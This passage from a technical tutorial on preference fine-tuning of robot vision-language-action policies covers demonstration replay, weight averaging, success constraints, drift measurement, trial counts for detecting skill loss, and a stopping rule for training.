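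Poyarkov and colleagues tested replaying demonstrations during reinforcement learning that rewarded task progress. After a million steps, OpenVLA trained this way succeeded 91% of the time in familiar scenes and 74% in unfamiliar ones, well above reinforcement learning alone and slightly below their best fading KL penalty. When OpenVLA imitated the demonstrations before reinforcement learning but didn't replay them during it, the rates were 87% and 69%. These tests measured generalization on the trained task and didn't check whether OpenVLA kept its other skills.

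Replay can also fail to preserve general vision and language ability. Yu and colleagues mixed equal amounts of robot data and visual questions, but performance on their visual tests still collapsed. Part of the difference from LIBERO may be that LIBERO replayed the same tasks it later tested, whereas general visual questions may not cover the material in a particular benchmark.

The closest example from preference training is *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device to a humanoid robot through a service that accepts training data but doesn't reveal the model's weights. A vision-language model proposed rewards for recorded rollouts, and 100 human comparisons determined which proposals to keep. A reward model trained on those proposals then scored each short section of new rollouts for progress, quality and safety.

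The researchers labeled a section "positive" if it scored in the top 30% among sections with similar starting views, and "negative" otherwise. They trained the model on both kinds and gave it the positive label at run time. Each training cycle restarted from the original model and included the two hours of human demonstrations for each task and the accumulated rollouts. After two cycles, success was close to 100% on the three tasks.

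Starting over avoids carrying one cycle's weight changes into the next, unlike the moving reference policy in the last section. Errors in the reward remain in the labels on the accumulated rollouts. The reward also covered task progress. CLIFT shows that preference-based improvement can work without a KL penalty in the training loss, but it doesn't show that the robot kept its other skills, because the tests covered only the three adapted tasks.

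### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging starts after training has finished. An engineer combines the base weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The merged policy is the base policy at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) applies this approach to VLAs. Merging needs no old data or further training, but the engineer has to test several values of α.

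The earlier example of one shared setting shows why averaging might help. Suppose fine-tuning moves the setting by 0.4, which raises the handle score by 0.4 and lowers the share of standing cups by $0.4^2$, or 16 percentage points. Averaging with α = 0.5 halves the movement, so the robot keeps half the gain in the handle score, while the share of standing cups falls by only four points instead of 16.

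A real network won't always behave so smoothly. An equal average of two sets of weights might be worse at both the preference and the task than either original, so it needs testing like any other checkpoint. Averaging also can't separate good changes from bad ones. If the fine-tuned robot turns the wrong cup, averaging may make this less common, but it will probably weaken the correct behavior too.

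### Putting the task back into the objective

None of these methods gives the robot a signal that dropping a cup is bad, and neither does staying close to the base policy. In the invented cup example, 15 of the 25 base rollouts with an outward handle end with the cup standing. Among policies that always point the handle outward, the one closest to the base policy in reverse KL keeps that proportion, so only 60% of its cups stand, compared with 80% before fine-tuning. A policy that always points the handle outward and leaves the cup standing is much better, but it is further from the base policy, at 1.90 nats rather than 1.39.

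The direct remedy is to add task success $s$ to the preference reward $r$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda s] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

In the simplest version, the engineer fixes the weight λ. A constraint instead sets a minimum success rate $s_{\min}$ and lets training find the weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, the program compares the measured success rate $\hat s$ with the minimum:

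$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(s_{\min} - \hat s)\big).$$

The step size η sets how quickly the weight λ changes. If the minimum success rate is 80%, the measured rate is 70% and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. When success exceeds the minimum, λ falls, which gives the preference more influence on training.

The next table gives the exact solutions for the cup robot, with a reward of 1 for an outward handle.

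| Objective | Handle outward | Cup standing | Both | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 25% | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| Handle reward, β = 0.25 | 95% | 61% | 57% | 1.12 |
| Handle reward, larger penalty (β = 1) | 48% | 74% | 29% | 0.12 |
| β = 0.25, at least 80% standing (λ = 0.23) | 94% | 80% | 74% | 1.16 |
| β = 0.25, at least 90% standing (λ = 0.43) | 93% | 90% | 83% | 1.27 |
| β = 0.25, success reward with λ = 1 | 93% | 99% | 92% | 1.47 |

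The larger KL penalty saves some cups by giving up half of the outward handles, while the 80% constraint saves more cups and gives up almost none of the handles. The constraint works because the base policy sometimes satisfies both goals, so training can favor those rollouts. A learned policy may not reach these exact solutions, but GRAPE's robot results are consistent with this pattern, since it did worse when its ranking left out task success.

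A fixed success reward is better when more success is always worth having and the engineer can say roughly how much preference satisfaction to trade for it. A constraint suits a robot that must meet a minimum success rate. It also avoids retuning λ by hand when the scale of a learned preference reward changes. However, a constraint allows success to fall to the minimum, so an engineer who wants no loss must set the minimum at the base policy's success rate.

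Constraints depend on reliable measurements during training. With 126 rollouts per batch and a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A large step size would make λ react to this noise, but a small one would leave the policy below the minimum for longer. The success measure must also be accurate, and Robometer was inaccurate on the drawer task. Simulator state or a simple physical sensor is safer where available.

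A larger KL penalty makes more sense when nobody can measure success during training, or when the skills at risk are for tasks that aren't run during training. The engineer could add a separate constraint for each old task, but with 20 tasks and 50 rollouts per task, each check would take 1,000 rollouts. Replaying old demonstrations would usually take less work.

Sometimes the preference and the constraint conflict, as with the simulated user whose preferred drop position lies outside the goal. The multiplier will then keep rising until the task outweighs the preference, so a steady climb is a reason to check for such a conflict before training further.

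## Measuring drift and deciding when to stop

A KL penalty, replayed demonstrations and a success constraint all make harm less likely, but none rules it out. Engineers therefore have to test the policy as it trains and decide in advance which results would end the run.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Seven measurements cover the failures described so far, though each can miss something.

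| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Preference score from the training signal | Errors in the signal |
| Preference satisfaction, judged afresh | Anything the judges weren't asked about, such as grip |
| Success on the adapted task | Failures that grow while success rises |
| Success on a fixed set of old tasks | Skills outside the set |
| Rates of named failures | Failures nobody has named |
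| KL divergence from the base policy | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Episode length | Why the robot became slower or faster |

The preference score is the easiest number to record and the least informative. When Luo and colleagues trained some drawer policies from a warm start (the second base policy described earlier), Robometer's average score rose by 0.061 with training on Robometer and by 0.056 with training on the simulator's measure of progress. From these scores, it was almost impossible to tell that wrong-object failures had increased only with Robometer training.

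To find out whether people prefer the checkpoint to the base policy, evaluators compare new rollouts from each without knowing which is which. The original labels can't replace these comparisons because they describe behavior from before training. A hundred comparisons are enough to estimate the checkpoint's win rate to within about ten percentage points.

Evaluators should also count named types of error in successful rollouts. In the drawer runs from the supervised base policy, wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, but the share of all rollouts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 points. The other 4.8 points came from rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers, which counted as successes.

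Failure types also help explain a low success rate. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) fine-tuned a policy trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts, far less often than before fine-tuning. The robot never left its starting pose in 89 of the 200 rollouts, so the policy failed mostly because it didn't start moving, rather than because it mishandled the cup.

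In tests on the physical robot, the team's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. When other people rechecked about a quarter of the rollouts, 6.25% of the answers differed. Hand-labeled failures are therefore worth rechecking before anyone acts on a rise of a few points.

Episode length can affect measured success when rollouts have a time limit. In the same study, success at turning a mug upright was higher on the real robot than in simulation, but it fell to a similar level when the real rollouts were cut off at the simulator's time limit. A preference for slow, careful movement could therefore lower measured success without any loss of skill.

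Some teams measure how closely a checkpoint predicts the actions in held-out demonstrations instead of running rollouts. *RACE* (2026) explains that the average error can mislead, because a policy can match a demonstration almost everywhere and still drop the object in one bad step, while a policy with many small, harmless deviations finishes the task. The paper instead scores each step and multiplies the scores along the trajectory, so one very bad step also lowers the result for every later step. In preference training, both measures are better suited to the old tasks, because a robot that has correctly learned to turn the handle outward should differ from demonstrations of the old behavior.

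Average success can also hold steady while a policy becomes narrower. Suppose a broad policy succeeds half the time in every scene, while a narrow one always succeeds in half the scenes and never in the rest. Both average 50%, but with ten attempts per scene, the broad policy succeeds at least once in 99.9% of scenes and the narrow one in 50%. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that later pretraining checkpoints had higher average success but did worse when the test allowed many attempts. Checkpoints with similar average success also gave different results after further training. An engineer who plans another round of preference training may therefore get better results by starting from an earlier checkpoint.

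Together, the measurements help distinguish over-optimization from skill loss. In over-optimization, the preference score keeps rising while fresh judgments get worse or a named failure becomes more common. In skill loss, success on old tasks falls, though fresh judgments of the preference may still be improving. If only the adapted task gets worse, someone has to watch the failed rollouts to see whether the robot has lost skill or the preference conflicts with the task. If KL grows but no outcome changes, training may be altering something nobody has measured.

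### Early stopping on the drawer task

In language models, the gold score peaks and then falls, so stopping near the peak keeps most of the gain. Success rates in the warm-start drawer runs had no such peak. The table gives changes from the base policy in percentage points, averaged over five runs per reward, with 512 test rollouts per policy. KL is in nats per decision, and each decision produces one action sequence. The combined reward is Robometer's score multiplied by the output of the small success classifier described earlier.

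| Iteration | Robometer: KL | Success | Wrong-object failures | Combined reward: KL | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Under Robometer, average success rose at every checkpoint, so a rule that stops training when success falls would never have stopped it. Stopping earlier would have reduced wrong-object failures but also given up most of the gain in success. For each extra percentage point of wrong-object failures, the policy had gained about 1.6 points of success by iteration 10 and 2.2 by iteration 40. These ratios are too noisy to show that early stopping worsens the trade-off, but they are no evidence that early stopping improves it.

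Changing the reward worked much better. By iteration 20, the combined reward had raised success slightly more than Robometer had by iteration 40. The policy had moved a little over half as far from the base policy as it had with Robometer, and wrong-object failures had not increased.

A rule based on falling success would have triggered in most of the drawer selector runs, where optimization was stronger, but even there it could miss the problem. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 9 to 24 while success fell only from 4 to 3 out of 32 rollouts, a drop that could easily be chance.

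A limit on wrong-object failures addresses the problem directly, but small increases take many rollouts to detect. In two of the five warm-start Robometer runs, the final increase was too small to distinguish from zero, even with 512 rollouts per policy. Detecting a true rise from 16.6% to 20.4% with 80% probability takes about 1,600 independent rollouts per policy, nearly a third as many as a training run uses. The check before training can find the same flaw with far fewer rollouts.

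### What a distance limit can do

Training on Robometer and training on simulator completion moved the drawer policies about equally far from the base policy. The table gives Luo and colleagues' figures for the supervised start, averaged over eight runs per reward.

| Training reward | Average KL per decision (nats) | Range across runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
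|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 2.46 | 2.23 to 2.78 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Simulator completion | 2.33 | 2.11 to 2.70 | +14.5 | +1.9 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so no distance limit could have stopped the harmful training without also stopping most of the useful training. The harm also depended on the starting point. Robometer policies from the warm start moved almost as far, but their wrong-object failures rose much less. A limit that was acceptable for one base policy may therefore allow much more harm with another.

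A distance limit is still useful because it restricts changes that nobody is measuring. A sudden jump in distance can also be a sign of a bug or a learning rate that is too high. To set the limit, the engineer can do a short pilot run, note how far the policy has moved when people start to clearly prefer its behavior, and add a margin.

The limit needs a stated unit because each drawer rollout contains 75 decisions, so 2.15 nats per decision is about 161 nats per rollout. Both figures also depend on the sampler's noise level. KL measured in scenes from the adapted task does not directly measure drift elsewhere. Recomputing it on observations from old-task rollouts would show where else the policy's actions have changed.

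### How many trials a drop takes to detect

In *FDPP*, success on Push-T fell from 98% to 90%. With 50 trials per policy, that would be 49 successes against 45. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.20, which means two equally good policies would produce a difference at least this unusual about a fifth of the time. Even a real drop of this size would produce a p-value below the usual 0.05 only about one time in five with 50 trials per policy.

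For true success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the approximate number of trials per policy that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

| True change | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 98% to 90% | 135 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 22.5% to 37.5% | 145 |

Fisher's test is more cautious than this formula and needs about 160 trials per policy for the first row.

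The last row matches the observed rates in an early hardware test by Luo and colleagues. With 40 trials per policy, the wrong-object failure rate was 22.5% for the warm-start policy and 37.5% after Robometer training, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.22). Their later test ran 120 trials per condition in rounds, with one trial of each policy per round in random order. In 26 rounds, the Robometer policy had a wrong-object failure and the policy trained on simulator completion did not. The reverse happened in 9 rounds. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

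Robot papers often use too few trials to detect differences of this size. *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO benchmark results that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant. The survey also warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or operator. If 50 trials consist of five layouts repeated ten times each, and outcomes within a layout have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 18 independent trials.

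To reduce such problems, the Toyota team used an image overlay to reset each starting scene and ran every policy in it, in random order, before moving to the next. The evaluators didn't know which policy was running.

### Testing as results arrive

An engineer who sees a worrying result after 30 trials will want to run more. But repeating an ordinary statistical test as results arrive makes a false alarm more likely. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall rate to about 19%.

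Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for comparing two policies' success rates. The engineer chooses a false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. For each number of completed trials, STEP gives the combinations of successes that are extreme enough to stop testing. It spreads the allowed false-alarm probability evenly over the planned trials.

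STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per checkpoint, depending on the planned maximum, to distinguish two checkpoints from one towel-folding run. The later checkpoint folded the towel in 92% of trials, compared with 56% for the earlier one, although its prediction error on held-out demonstrations was only 16% lower. Close comparisons need many more trials. In a test of one policy in two sets of scenes, 100 trials in each weren't enough to separate success rates of 59% and 68%. The researchers estimated that confident separation would take about 500.

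Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score with a fixed range, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Their method, N-SCORE, needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. It starts with an evidence value of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big].$$

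Here $r_1$ is the score of policy 1, which may be the better policy, $r_0$ is the other policy's score, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 based on earlier pairs. If policy 1 isn't better, the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

To detect skill loss, the engineer enters the base policy as policy 1 and the checkpoint as policy 0. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and each trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each pair of trials multiplies $X$ by 1.5 if only the base policy succeeds, halves it if only the checkpoint succeeds, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If only the base policy succeeds in eight straight pairs, $X$ reaches 25.6, which is enough to conclude that skill has fallen.

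Partial credit can expose a decline before the robot starts to fail whole tasks, but the scoring has to be specific. Giving credit for opening any drawer, rather than the correct one, would introduce the same error as Robometer.

Testing many old tasks also creates more chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the tests, so a total of 5% across 20 tasks leaves 0.25% for each. Detecting a drop from 98% to 90% on one task then takes about 255 trials per policy instead of 135. Averaging over all the tasks needs fewer trials but can hide a serious loss. If success on one task falls from 90% to zero, the 20-task average falls by only 4.5 points.

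### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and an engineer tests each in 50 rollouts. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 88%, because choosing the best result also selects for luck. If the base policy's true rate was 88%, the chosen checkpoint would seem to match it despite being eight percentage points worse.

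The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint in new trials that were not used to choose it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a paper outside robotics, compares the starting model and five later checkpoints on a development set, fixes the choice, and only then uses a separate test set. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies software agents that work in a computer terminal, also keeps its final benchmarks out of the selection. It analyzes the full training curves separately, because a method can deteriorate late in training and still get a good final result from an earlier checkpoint.

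Luo and colleagues decided in advance to report iteration 40 instead of choosing among checkpoints. This is a good way to compare rewards, but an engineer who wants a usable robot will usually need to choose.

A checkpoint chosen in simulation may also be wrong for a physical robot. The Toyota team found that the best checkpoint generally came earlier for simulated tasks than for real ones, so they fine-tuned for 10,000 steps in simulation and 30,000 on real tasks. They left better selection methods to future work. A policy meant for a physical robot should have its final trials on one.

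### A stopping rule

An engineer can combine these measurements into a stopping rule before training starts. The numbers below are for a hypothetical cup robot whose base policy succeeds in 90% of old-task rollouts.

1. **Measure the base policy.** Run it several hundred times on the adapted task and the old tasks, and record success, named failures and episode length.
2. **Set the limits.** For example, old-task success may fall by at most five percentage points, and the rates of dropped cups and wrong cups may each rise by at most three.
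3. **Set a distance budget.** Take it from a pilot run and record the sampler settings with it.
4. **Test each checkpoint.** Use 100 old-task rollouts and a separate set on the adapted task. If a result crosses a limit, confirm it with 300 new rollouts of the same kind.
5. **Stop training** when the new rollouts confirm that the policy has crossed a limit, when the distance budget runs out, or when fresh preference judgments stop improving.
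6. **Run a final test.** Choose the checkpoint that people like best among those within every limit, and compare it with the base policy in new trials.

The confirmation in step 4 is necessary because small samples often cross a limit by chance. If old-task success stays at 90%, a test of 100 rollouts has a 4% chance of showing a drop of more than five points. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. If success has fallen to 80%, a single test will raise the alarm 87% of the time. The confirming rollouts should be evaluated separately, because combining them with the rollouts that raised the alarm would count some of the same chance failures again.

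Very rare failures need a different calculation. If a failure doesn't occur in 100 independent rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 rollouts without that failure. For a failure like hitting a person, the engineer should treat a single case as crossing the limit.

The final test has to show that any loss is small, and failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that. If both policies have a true success rate of 90%, ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points takes about 445 trials per policy, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate. At one minute per trial, that is about 15 hours for the two policies. Ruling out a ten-point loss takes about 110 trials per policy, or under four hours in total. An engineer with one robot may have to accept the wider margin, and should say so when reporting the result.

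### When a policy crosses a limit

The response depends on which limit the policy crossed. If a named failure has become more common, or people no longer like the behavior that the preference signal scores highly, the engineer needs to change the signal. Rescoring the checkpoint's stored rollouts can show whether the unwanted behavior earns a high score. After fixing the signal, the engineer should usually restart training from the base policy. In the drawer runs, wrong-object failures had already risen on average by iteration 10, so going back to an earlier checkpoint would have kept some of the damage.

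If old-task success has fallen but the preference scores are accurate, the restraint is too weak. The engineer can return to the last checkpoint within the limits and replay more old data, add a success term, or increase the KL penalty. Resuming training from that checkpoint without any changes will probably reduce old-task success again.

If the policy has used up its distance budget but stayed within every other limit, the budget may have been too small for the policy to learn the preference. The engineer can extend the budget once, by an amount fixed in advance, after testing the policy on more old tasks. Raising the budget every time the policy reaches it would leave the policy with no distance limit.

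If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the engineer can resume training. But the next candidate needs a new set of test trials, because the results of the old ones have now influenced a decision.
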